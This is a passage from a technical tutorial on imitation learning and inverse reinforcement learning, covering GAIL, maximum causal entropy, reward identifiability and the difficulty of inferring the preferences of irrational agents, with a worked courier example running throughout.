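The last two rows of the game's results are the same, so the bad driver added nothing beyond the designer's list of good and bad features. If the designer is unsure whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. No policy can exceed the expert on both, so when every feature has its negative in the list, v* falls to zero and the apprentice goes back to mimicking the expert.

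Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, write both methods as minimising the learner's largest shortfall against the expert over a chosen class of rewards. If the reward weights have length at most 1, that shortfall is the distance between the learner's and the expert's feature expectations. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, it is the learner's largest shortfall on any single feature. Both older algorithms must solve a full planning problem in every round. Ho and colleagues instead improve a single policy in small steps estimated from sample runs, which allowed them to train neural networks on tasks with more than 600 continuous inputs.

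### Matching every state and action

Somebody still has to choose the features. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, do without them by matching the policy's occupancy measure, which is how often, with later visits discounted, it visits each state and takes each action there:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s), summed over all times t

The value of a policy is the sum of ρ(s, a)R(s, a) over all states and actions. A learner with the expert's occupancy measure therefore receives the same total reward as the expert under every possible reward function, including those that no list of features would capture. Ho and Ermon also use the fact that each occupancy measure corresponds to exactly one policy, so occupancy matching and cloning have the same target when data is unlimited. With limited data, they can produce different policies because cloning minimises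 mistakes in the states the expert visited, while occupancy matching minimises differences between the learner's and expert's whole runs.

Exact matching is useless with a limited set of recordings, because the learner would have to avoid every state and action that the recordings happen to lack. Ho and Ermon's method, known as GAIL, replaces it with a contest between two neural networks:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
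2. Train a discriminator, D(s, a), to estimate the probability that a given state and action came from the learner and not from the expert.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with −log D(s, a) as the reward, so that behaviour the discriminator takes for the expert's earns more. Keep the step small.
4. Repeat.

The discriminator is trained to maximise the average of log D on the learner's data plus the average of log(1 − D) on the expert's. The best discriminator outputs ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_E), the learner's share of all visits to that state and action. Its score is, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are equal.

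The discriminator's output is not a reliable measure of what the expert wants, because it also depends on the learner's policy. In the courier example, the expert takes the icy road on 80% of mornings throughout, so any change in the output comes from the learner's policy.

| Learner's share of icy mornings | D(icy) | D(dry) | Reward for icy | Reward for dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
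| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 1.61 |

The discriminator rewards whichever road the learner takes less often than the expert does. Because it measures the remaining gap between the two, it rewards both roads equally once the learner matches the expert, although the courier prefers the icy one by 2. A new courier trained on the final discriminator would have no preference. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) likewise notes that the learned reward might not correspond to a true one, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) doesn't class GAIL fully as inverse reinforcement learning, because GAIL doesn't recover the reward.

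Ho and Ermon prove that inferring an unrestricted reward by the maximum entropy method, and then training a policy on that reward, yields exactly the expert's occupancy measure. The reward values act as Lagrange multipliers, one for each state and action, that hold the policy to the expert's frequencies. Anyone who only wants the policy can match those frequencies directly, without inferring the reward.

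### Comparisons with cloning

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. On most of the harder tasks, GAIL reached at least 70% of the expert's performance with every amount of data they tried. It matched the expert on the humanoid, while cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning did better at reaching for a target with an arm, where it needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. The two feature-based methods did worse than random actions on a four-legged robot, which suggests that they depend heavily on well-chosen features.

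Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) compare imitation learning methods in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, giving each method 64 expert demonstrations per task. OPT-AIL is a newer adversarial method that doesn't use a model of the environment. MB-AIL, the paper's own method, learns such a model from its practice runs. The scores are percentages of the expert's score.

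| Method | One-legged hopper | Two-legged walker | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 79% | 58% | 6% |
| GAIL | 89% | 81% | 27% |
| OPT-AIL | 95% | 91% | 34% |
| MB-AIL | 96% | 90% | 99% |

The order agrees with the 2016 results, but GAIL's 27% on the humanoid is far below its earlier success on that task, so such figures depend heavily on the set-up. The new figures are also averages over only three training runs.

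Why matching does better is less settled. Ho and Ermon pointed to compounding error, but Foster and colleagues later proved that cloning can avoid the quadratic growth of that error. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, conclude from cloning's success that a learner does not always have to practise in the environment. Li and colleagues offer a different explanation. Cloning must identify the right policy among all candidates, whereas their method must identify a reward and learns the rest from practice. If the candidate rewards are simpler than the candidate policies, their method needs fewer demonstrations than cloning. In their tests, halving the width of the reward network barely changed the score, while cutting the policy network from 1,024 units per layer to 256 reduced it from 4,170 to 705.

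Their theory also identifies cases in which cloning should win. If a courier always takes the icy road, one morning reveals the whole policy, but measuring how often the van arrives takes many mornings. When the expert is deterministic and the environment is random, the bounds imply that halving the error takes about twice as many demonstrations for cloning and four times as many for MB-AIL. Zhou and colleagues obtain the better rate for a matching method even when the expert randomises, but for an objective with extra penalty terms, not for the plain difference in performance.

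Continuous actions give another reason to expect matching to help. A matching method that trains in the real environment collects data on how its own errors grow, so Simchowitz and colleagues' exponential lower bound for learning from demonstrations alone does not apply to it.

### Where the dynamics enter

Counting the expert's outcomes requires only the recordings, but counting the learner's requires working out where a new policy would lead, which depends on the transition probabilities. Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner knows these probabilities. GAIL learns from live runs instead, and needed about as many as it took to train the expert from the true reward. MB-AIL estimates a model as it learns, and needed about 90,000 steps of practice on the humanoid, compared with 220,000 for OPT-AIL. Syed and Schapire sketch a way to estimate the transitions from the demonstrations alone, by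 treating every action the expert rarely took as leading to a dead end.

A wrong simulator leads to a wrong policy, which is easiest to see when the recordings contain only states, as motion-capture data do. *Partial Motion Imitation for Learning Cart Pushing with Legged Manipulators* (2026) notes that a version of adversarial imitation for such data is widely used for animated characters and walking robots. Suppose the apprentice knows only that the courier reaches the door on 92% of mornings. In a simulator with the correct p = 0.9, the apprentice has to take the icy road on 80% of mornings to match that figure. If the simulator uses p = 0.7, it matches the figure by taking the icy road on only 27% of mornings. On the real road it then earns about 6.5 a morning instead of the expert's 7.6. *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (2022) states more generally that occupancy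 matching scales well to large tasks but is not robust to a mismatch in dynamics.

The mismatch can also be between the expert's body and the learner's. Engineers who train humanoid robots on human motion first map the recorded movements onto the robot's joints, which can produce feet that slide or sink into the floor. In *PDM*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that the robot can't reproduce these flaws, so a discriminator can keep using them to tell the recordings from the robot's motion, and its reward stops carrying useful information. They therefore train a second policy alongside the robot's, rewarding it for following the recorded motion in simulation and for keeping its states similar to those of the robot's policy. The discriminator then compares the two policies, whose motions obey the same physics. On a real robot, the resulting policy walked in the desired style, recovered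 from disturbances, climbed obstacles and did a flip on command.

### Language models

With text, the learner gets the dynamics for free. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe a language model as a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The transition appends the token to the text. Nobody has to estimate it, and the model can practise as much as the computing budget allows. What is missing is the reward. (This applies only while the model writes alone. A user's reply or the output of a tool comes from outside, and brings back unknown dynamics.)

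Language models usually learn from demonstrations through supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning of answers that experts wrote. Here cloning is already a form of outcome matching, because the probability of a complete answer is the product of the model's token probabilities and doesn't depend on any external dynamics. Raising the log-probability of the recorded tokens therefore moves the model's distribution over complete answers towards the experts'. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the two distributions would be the same, and a separate matching method would not improve on cloning.

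Short of that limit, a matching method penalises errors differently from fine-tuning. Suppose experts give two answers equally often, and the model gives each 45% of the time and produces nonsense in the other 10%. In fine-tuning, the nonsense affects the loss only indirectly, by lowering the average log-probability of the experts' answers by 0.105. GAIL's discriminator scores the model's own output. An optimal discriminator would give the nonsense a reward of 0 and each good answer 0.75, so the policy update would directly discourage the nonsense. A reward learned from demonstrations can also score answers to prompts that no expert has answered, to the extent that it generalises to them.

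Li and colleagues' bounds suggest when this could reduce the number of demonstrations needed. If transitions are deterministic and the expert varies its choices, as human writers do, the error of both approaches shrinks at the same rate with more data. Any reduction then depends on whether the candidate rewards are simpler than the candidate policies, or roughly, whether judging an answer is easier than writing one. These are theoretical reasons to expect a gain over supervised fine-tuning, but they don't establish its size on real language models. The success of reinforcement learning from human feedback doesn't establish it either, because the rewards there come mainly from people comparing or ranking answers, which provides information that demonstrations don't contain.

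## Inferring a reward from a model of how the expert chooses

An apprentice that has only matched the courier's outcomes can't work out what to do when the ice gets worse, because it hasn't learned what the courier was trading off. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward, which an engineer can then combine with new transition probabilities. This requires a model of the expert's behaviour, since the same record implies different rewards under different assumptions about how the expert chose.

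### Which costs make a controller optimal?

The problem is older than machine learning. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kálmán asked which costs, if any, a given controller minimises. In the simplest case, a deviation x from some target changes according to

dx/dt = ax + bu

where the control is u = −kx, so the controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation. The candidate costs have the form qx² + ru², added up over all future time. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence*, give the general conditions for optimality, which reduce here to

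q/r = k² − 2ak/b

With a = b = 1 and k = 3, the ratio is 3, so the controller acts as though the penalty for a deviation is three times the penalty for a push of the same size. The controller depends only on this ratio, so doubling both penalties leaves it unchanged.

With k = 1.5, the controller still brings the deviation back to zero, but the ratio is −0.75, and no sensible cost of this form makes the controller optimal. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) proved in *Optimality of linear control systems* that if the cost may also include a term in x times u, every controller of this kind minimises some quadratic cost. Here, (u + 1.5x)² is such a cost, since it is zero whenever u = −1.5x. It penalises only departures from what the controller already does, so calling the controller optimal explains nothing unless we restrict the allowed costs.

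Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, took the question to Markov decision processes and described the whole set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, the expert's action matters only through where it leads. The policy is then optimal exactly when

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for every state s and action a

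where V is the value of the expert's policy. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this condition from the definition of an optimal policy. For a fixed policy, V is a weighted sum of the rewards, so every condition is a linear inequality and standard software can find rewards that satisfy them all.

An expert's behaviour is optimal under far too many rewards for optimality alone to identify the right one. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that every policy is optimal for a reward of zero everywhere. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward under which the expert beats the alternatives by the widest margin, preferring rewards that are zero in most states. According to Rawat and Rust, Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that real experts are inconsistent and care about things that any list of features leaves out, so the recorded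 behaviour need not beat every alternative.

A strictly optimal courier who uses both roads must find them equally good. With p = 0.9, the icy road's advantage of 3 − 0.1V would have to be zero, so a delivery would be worth 30. We would infer the same value whether the courier took the icy road on 99% of mornings or on 1%, because strict optimality doesn't determine how often the courier chooses each of two equally good roads.

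One remedy is to keep the inequalities but loosen them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each demonstrator falls short of the best policy by at most a stated amount, and keeps every reward consistent with that assumption. If the courier loses at most 0.4 a morning, then V lies between 10 and 35. Adding a second courier, who takes the icy road on 95% of mornings and loses at most 0.1, narrows the range to between 10 and 31. The method needs no theory of why people choose badly, but it does need a bound on how much they lose. Most of the field has instead adopted a model in which the frequency of each choice gives information about the reward.

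### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart and colleagues' own proposal starts from outcome matching. Many policies may match the expert's feature expectations, and the principle of maximum entropy selects the one that is most random in every other respect. If the courier also picks one of two identical vans each morning, and no feature mentions vans, the selected policy picks each van half the time. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

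maximise H(π) = E[ −Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ], subject to μ(π) = μ_E

H is the causal entropy, which measures how unpredictable each action is to someone who knows the current state. To solve the problem, one attaches a multiplier to each feature and maximises

H(π) + w · (μ(π) − μ_E)

For fixed multipliers w, this is an ordinary planning problem in which w · φ(s, a) is the reward and randomness earns a bonus. The multipliers that enforce the match are therefore the weights of a reward function. Within a single state, the best policy maximises the sum of π(a)(Q(a) − log π(a)) over the actions, and setting the derivative to zero makes π(a) proportional to exp Q(a). Working backwards from later states to earlier ones gives the soft Bellman equations, shown here with the rationality parameter β written out:

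Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

The ordinary Bellman equation uses the largest Q-value in place of the second line. For the courier, exp(βQ) equals 2 to the power Q, so the soft value of standing at the depot is the base-2 logarithm of 256 + 64, or 8.32. The best road alone has a value of 8, and the courier's actual mixture of roads averages 7.6. The soft value is 0.72 higher than that average because it includes a bonus for randomness.

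This bonus affects earlier decisions. Suppose three routes to a village have the same total reward. One is separate from the start, and the other two share their first stretch before dividing. A softmax over ordinary Q-values gives the two first turns equal probability, so the separate route gets half the traffic and the others get a quarter each. In the soft equations, the later junction is worth more because it offers a choice, and each route gets a third. This even split is more plausible if the two routes that share a first stretch differ substantially afterwards than if they only pass a roundabout on different sides.

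The word "causal" matters only when transitions are random. Ziebart's first version, from 2008, maximised the entropy of whole runs, including the randomness of the environment. Gleave and Toyer explain that this builds in a bias towards actions with uncertain results. In the courier's case, the ice would add 0.47 to the icy road's score, since an outcome with a 90% chance carries 0.47 bits of uncertainty. An observer who saw the usual 80% would then conclude that a delivery is worth 14.7.

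### Fitting the weights

We can also find the same reward by fitting its weights with maximum likelihood. This works as in behavioural cloning, except that the candidate policies are limited to those that some reward would produce. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2022) prove in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* that this likelihood problem and the entropy problem are equivalent when rewards are linear in the features.

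The slope of the log-likelihood is simple. Since log π(a | s) = β(Q(s, a) − V(s)), raising a weight makes a recorded action more probable if the action leads to more of that feature than the policy's average action does. Added up over a run, and apart from the constant factor β, this gives

slope = μ_E − μ(π_w)

which is the expert's feature expectations minus the model's. The fitting procedure is then a loop:

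1. Start with any weights.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equations for those weights to get a policy.
3. Follow that policy through the transition probabilities to find its feature expectations.
4. Raise the weight of each feature that the expert produces more of than the model, and lower the others.
5. Return to step 2 until the gaps close.

Suppose an observer knows the costs of the two roads and wants to infer the value of a delivery, V. The courier delivers on 92% of mornings. The loop starts at V = 0 and moves V by 5 for each percentage point of difference between the observed delivery rate and the rate the model predicts.

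| Round | Value of a delivery | Model's icy mornings | Model's deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 88.9% | 91.1% |
| 2 | 4.4 | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| 3 | 7.2 | 83.0% | 91.7% |
| 4 | 8.7 | 81.5% | 91.9% |

The value converges to 10, where the model takes the icy road on 80% of mornings and delivers on 92%. For linear rewards, the likelihood has no local maxima below the global one, so the starting point doesn't matter.

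Step 2 takes the most computation because it solves a complete planning problem every time the weights change. Zeng and colleagues avoid this by alternating between one improvement to the policy and one adjustment to the reward. They prove that the policy keeps up with the changing reward, and that after K rounds the average error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K, even when the reward is a neural network. In simulated robot tasks, the rewards they learned worked better in changed environments than those learned by competing methods.

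A single best estimate of the reward doesn't show how uncertain it is. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) instead start from a prior probability for each reward, multiply it by the probability of the recorded actions under that reward, and rescale the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. Suppose a delivery is worth 5, 10 or 20, with equal prior probability. After 8 icy mornings out of 10, the probabilities are 36%, 39% and 25%, so the observer has learned very little. After 80 out of 100, they are 29%, 70% and 1%. Ramachandran and Amir use ordinary Q-values in the softmax, so they treat the courier's variation as error. In larger problems a computer has to sample from the posterior, and Gleave and Toyer note that by 2022 the approach had worked only in fairly simple environments. More data can't help separate rewards that predict exactly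 the same behaviour, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior.

### Hidden payoffs instead of noise

Economists reached the same equations from the opposite view of the expert. The standard example is John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. An old engine costs more to maintain, while replacing it is expensive but lowers later maintenance costs. The state in Rust's model is the mileage since the last replacement.

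Zurcher sometimes treated two buses with the same mileage differently. Rust's model treats these choices as consistent, because Zurcher also knew how the engine sounded and which mechanics were free, while the record contains only the mileage. The model therefore adds a hidden term to each option's payoff, as in the economists' account of the courier, and assumes that Zurcher always picks the option with the highest total.

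If the hidden terms follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and vary independently from month to month, the expected value of the best option is (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)), which is the soft value from the entropy method. It appears here because Zurcher expects to take advantage of next month's hidden terms as well. The choice probabilities are again softmax, so a strictly optimal planner with private information produces the same record of choices as a planner who earns a bonus for randomness.

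A toy version with invented numbers shows how the calculation accounts for future costs. A fresh engine costs nothing to maintain for a month and is worn from then on. A worn engine costs 2 a month to maintain, and replacing it costs K and provides a fresh engine next month. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, suppose the manager replaces 20% of worn engines each month. The log-odds of replacement are then log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. An observer who ignored the future would set 2 − K equal to this and conclude that K = 3.4. The soft Bellman equations value a worn engine at −17.8 and a fresh one at −16.0, so having a fresh engine next month adds 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.6 to the log-odds of replacement, which gives K = 5.0. The observer underestimates K because replacement also saves money after the current month.

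The two stories give the same choice probabilities but have different implications for how well the expert is doing. In the hidden-payoff story, the courier takes the dry road only when something unrecorded favours it. The average hidden term for a road on the mornings when the courier takes it is −log π(a)/β, which is 2.32 for the dry road and 0.32 for the icy one.

| | Courier makes mistakes | Courier has hidden reasons |
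|---|---|---|
| Average worth of an icy morning | 8 | 8.32 |
| Average worth of a dry morning | 6 | 8.32 |
| Effect of a rule to always take the icy road | gains 0.40 a morning | loses 0.32 a morning |

A manager who interpreted the record as error would impose the rule, which would make the courier worse off if the hidden reasons were real. Rawat and Rust also mention an interpretation common in machine learning, that the agent likes to randomise, but they remark that it is unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy.

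The economists' version assumes that the hidden terms are drawn independently each time, although an engine that rattles this month will probably rattle next month. Rawat and Rust call both this assumption and the Gumbel distribution restrictive, and say that economists adopt them largely to keep the computation manageable. Economists traditionally fit the model with a nested loop like the one above. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller introduced a shortcut that estimates the choice probabilities directly from the data and converts their log-odds into differences in Q-values. This removes the need to solve the planning problem for every guess, but errors in the estimated probabilities carry through to the reward.

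### Route preferences in Google Maps

Road networks suit this method well. The transitions are known, because turning left reliably leads to the road on the left, and people record millions of trips while navigating. Learning a reward also has an advantage over copying drivers, because the same road rewards apply to every destination, whereas a copied policy needs a separate set of turns for each one.

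The routing model in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) has about 200 million states, one for each stretch of road. Nearly all of its 360 million parameters each adjust the penalty for a single connection between roads. Solving the soft Bellman equations at this scale is slow, and can fail when the penalties get close to zero. The soft value sums over all possible routes, including those that circle the block, so it becomes infinite if the penalty for circling is small enough. The researchers therefore used the soft equations for only the first ten steps from the recorded route, and an ordinary shortest-path search for the rest. This trained 70% faster than the full method and was slightly more accurate.

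Accuracy was the share of trips on which the model's best route exactly matched the traveller's. Worldwide, driving accuracy rose from 42.8% with hand-tuned penalties to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. For mopeds and scooters, tested in nine metropolitan areas, the relative gain was about 24%.

| Model of the traveller | Simple linear reward | Neural network plus a cost for each connection |
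|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best route | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Softmax over ordinary Q-values | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Full soft Bellman equations | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Ten soft steps, then shortest path | 45.5% | 50.3% |

Allowing for some randomness adds about three percentage points, and the richer reward adds more than four. The three random models perform almost equally well. With the richer reward, the new method beats the next best by only 0.4% in relative terms, so most of the headline gain comes from replacing hand-tuned penalties with a detailed learned reward.

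Some of that reward reflects errors in the map data rather than drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large positive adjustment for it. The adjustment improved the recommendations by compensating for the error, but it isn't evidence that drivers like gated roads.

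### Rewards that fit equally well

Even with an exact behavioural model, exact transition probabilities and unlimited data, many rewards fit the expert's behaviour equally well. Some differ only by a constant. Adding 5 to the reward of every step doesn't affect behaviour in a task that never ends or has a fixed length, since every policy gains equally. It does matter if the expert can finish early, because longer routes then gain more in total. Softmax choice at least rules out a reward of zero everywhere, under which the courier would use both roads equally often.

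Potential shaping is harder to rule out. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that one can assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and change the reward to

R̃(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing which policies are best. The expert collects the potential of each state on arrival and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole run the payments cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state, which no action can affect. For the courier, let Φ be 10 at the customer's door and 0 everywhere else.

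| Event | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the icy road and arrives | −1 | 9 |
| Takes the icy road and ends in the ditch | −1 | −1 |
| Takes the dry road and arrives | −4 | 6 |
| Hands over the parcel | 10 | 0 |

The shaped courier cares about reaching the door but not about handing over the parcel. With p = 0.9, the icy road is still worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 = 8 and the dry road 6, so the shaping doesn't change the courier's behaviour. If p falls to 0.7, both roads are worth 6 under either reward, so both rewards predict that the courier will use each road half the time.

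The problem arises when the reward has only one number for each state and action, as it usually does. At p = 0.9, the shaped rewards averaged over outcomes are 8 for the icy road and 6 for the dry one. If p falls to 0.7 and an observer keeps those numbers, the observer will still predict that the expert takes the icy road on 80% of mornings, instead of the correct 50%.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the rewards of this type that fit a given softmax policy:

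R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

We can choose any function v, and each choice gives exactly one reward for which v is the soft value. With v equal to 8.32 at the depot, 10 at the door and 0 in the ditch, the formula returns the courier's true costs of −1 and −4. With v = 0 everywhere, it gives −0.32 and −2.32, and no reward for the delivery. A courier with this second reward prefers the icy road for its own sake, but takes it exactly as often as the first. The policy therefore leaves one number undetermined for each state, so we can't tell from it how much of an action's appeal is immediate and how much comes from where it leads.

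Maximum entropy does not settle this either, because it selects one policy among those that match the expert, and several rewards may produce that policy. If the observer doesn't know how much the courier saves by taking the short road, every combination of saving and V in which the saving minus 0.1V equals 2 gives the same 80%.

In 2002, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar published a result similar to Cao and colleagues' for the hidden-payoff model. Economists usually remove the freedom by assuming the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, which supplies exactly as many facts as were missing. The remaining rewards then follow from the log-odds. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is far from harmless, since a wrong anchor fits the data just as well as a right one. In the bus example, the estimate K = 5.0 depends on setting the maintenance cost to 2. Setting it to zero would have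 given K = 1.2 from the same record.

Some anchors are easier to defend than others. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people who read serialised fiction, in which the anchor is the option to stop reading. A reader who stops gets nothing more from the series and pays nothing more for it, so it is reasonable to set the payoff of stopping to zero.

Another option is to restrict the reward to depend only on the state. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 method related to GAIL whose discriminator has separate parts for the reward and the potential. If the true reward depends only on the state and the transitions are deterministic, the reward part recovers it up to a constant. In one test, researchers trained both methods on a simulated four-legged ant and then disabled two of its legs. GAIL's policy failed completely, but the recovered reward still described where the ant should go, and an ant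 trained on it learned to crawl. The courier example meets neither condition, because the ice is random and the costs depend on the roads taken.

### Watching the expert in several environments

Observation can replace some of these assumptions if the surroundings change while the reward stays the same. Suppose the observer knows neither the saving from the short road, c, nor the value of a delivery, V. In the first winter p is 0.9 and the courier takes the icy road on 80% of mornings. In the second winter p is 0.7 and the share is 50%. Each winter gives one equation:

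c − 0.1V = 2

c − 0.3V = 0

Together, the two winters give V = 10 and c = 3. The other rewards that fit the first winter don't fit the second. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough in general to determine the reward up to a constant, provided their transition probabilities differ enough in how actions affect the future. Two experts with the same reward but different discounts can also be enough. The result assumes that β is known. Otherwise, the two winters would determine only βV and βc, which give the ratio of V to c but not their sizes.

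Two nearly identical winters satisfy the theorem, but when data are limited, small errors can change the answer substantially. Suppose p had been 0.89 in the second winter, where the true share of icy mornings is 78.9%, and the observer's estimate of that share was one percentage point too low. The equations would then give V = 18.5 instead of 10. At p = 0.7, the same error would give V = 10.3.

This makes the choice of environment important when demonstrations are hard to collect. A robotics laboratory can easily change the weight or friction of an object, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide which environment to use next. Each round, the learner chooses one environment from a fixed list and asks for a small batch of demonstrations in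 it. It first cycles through the list until its estimate of the reward is roughly right. From then on, it picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

They measure what an environment can reveal by calculating how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to a small change in the reward. The courier's first winter does not show how far c and V could rise together. The table shows how much a morning at other levels of ice would reveal about this, relative to a morning at p = 0.7.

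| Chance of getting through | Icy mornings | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 79% | 0.002 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2.6 |
| 0.3 | 6% | 2.0 |
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.6 |

The best choice is much icier than the first winter but not the iciest available. When the road is completely blocked, the courier almost always avoids it, whatever the value of a delivery, so we learn little about that value from each morning.

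Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds, the worst loss from using the inferred reward in any environment on the list shrinks roughly as 1/n, regardless of the list's length. For environments outside the list, some error may remain however many demonstrations the expert gives, because none of the listed environments reveals the relevant part of the reward. In their experiments, the method learned an equally transferable reward from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed. The guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert follows the softmax rule with a known β. The bound on the loss grows in proportion to how far the expert falls short of that rule.

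## When the expert is not rational in the way assumed

The courier's 80% implied a delivery value of 10 only because we also knew β and what the courier believed about the ice. If we know nothing but the costs of the two roads, the record supplies a single equation,

β × (3 − (1 − p)V) = ln 4

where p is the chance of getting through that the courier believes in. Four very different couriers satisfy it, and each takes the icy road on 80% of mornings.

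| Value of a delivery, V | Believed chance, p | β | Icy road's advantage, as the courier sees it | Icy mornings once the courier knows the road is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.39 | 1 | 98% |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.39 | 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.6 | −1.39 | −1 | 2% |

The first courier is a little careless. The second chooses more carefully but worries more about the ice. The third chooses as carefully as the second but carries a parcel worth twice as much. The fourth thinks the dry road is better but usually takes the icy one anyway, perhaps out of bravado. Their behaviour diverges when conditions change. Gritting the road would distinguish the fourth courier from the others. The second and third would still behave alike, but if both learned that p was 0.7, the second would take the icy road half the time and the third on fewer than 2% of mornings.

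### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state the problem in its most general form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They assume that the observer already knows the environment and the person's policy, which is what the person would do in every state, so further observation adds nothing. The observer then has to split the policy into a reward and a planner that turns the reward into that policy. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes.

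Any reward is compatible with the observed policy, because there is a planner that returns that policy whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

Take a courier who always uses the icy road. At least three odd explanations, which the paper calls degenerate, fit perfectly:

- The courier wants nothing, and takes the icy road whatever the reward.
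- The courier receives 1 for doing whatever the courier in fact does and 0 for anything else, and picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The courier loses 1 for doing whatever the courier in fact does, and picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Every sensible explanation of the expert's behaviour has an opposite that also fits. If a courier's record fits someone who values deliveries and plans well, it also fits someone who hates deliveries and plans as badly as possible. This ambiguity is worse than the one that remains under a correct behavioural model, where the candidate rewards at least agree on which policies are better in the recorded environment.

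The consequences could be serious when a machine acts on someone's behalf without knowing their planner. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy the machine follows, some reward consistent with the record makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward.

### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

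Scientists who face several explanations that fit equally well usually prefer the simplest. One can measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that this preference does not help here:

1. Every planner and reward that fit the record already contain the policy, since applying the planner to the reward produces it. A program for the policy therefore needs only a few more instructions than a program for the simplest fitting pair.
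2. A few further instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the second one, they amount to "pay 1 if the action matches the policy, and choose the best-paid action".
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a few instructions of the simplest pair that exists.

The paper argues, but doesn't prove, that a sensible pair is much longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias acts. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper's planner would include such details, but the policy alone doesn't supply them. It doesn't determine which purchases were mistakes, and judgements about that differ between cultures and even change within one person over time. If the argument is right, a simplicity rule strongly favours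 the degenerate pairs, because the usual version of the rule halves an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit of program length.

The result about opposite rewards can be proved because reversing the sign of both planner and reward takes only a few instructions. But a few instructions can still matter under this rule, since a difference of ten bits shifts the odds by a factor of about 1,000. The shorter explanation isn't guaranteed to be the right one, and a different programming language could reverse which explanation is shorter. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, although there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

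They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting computing time as well as program length still leaves degenerate pairs near the minimum. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs above, but it allows hybrids that use one of them in some states and another in the rest.

### Assumptions, further tasks and evidence from inside

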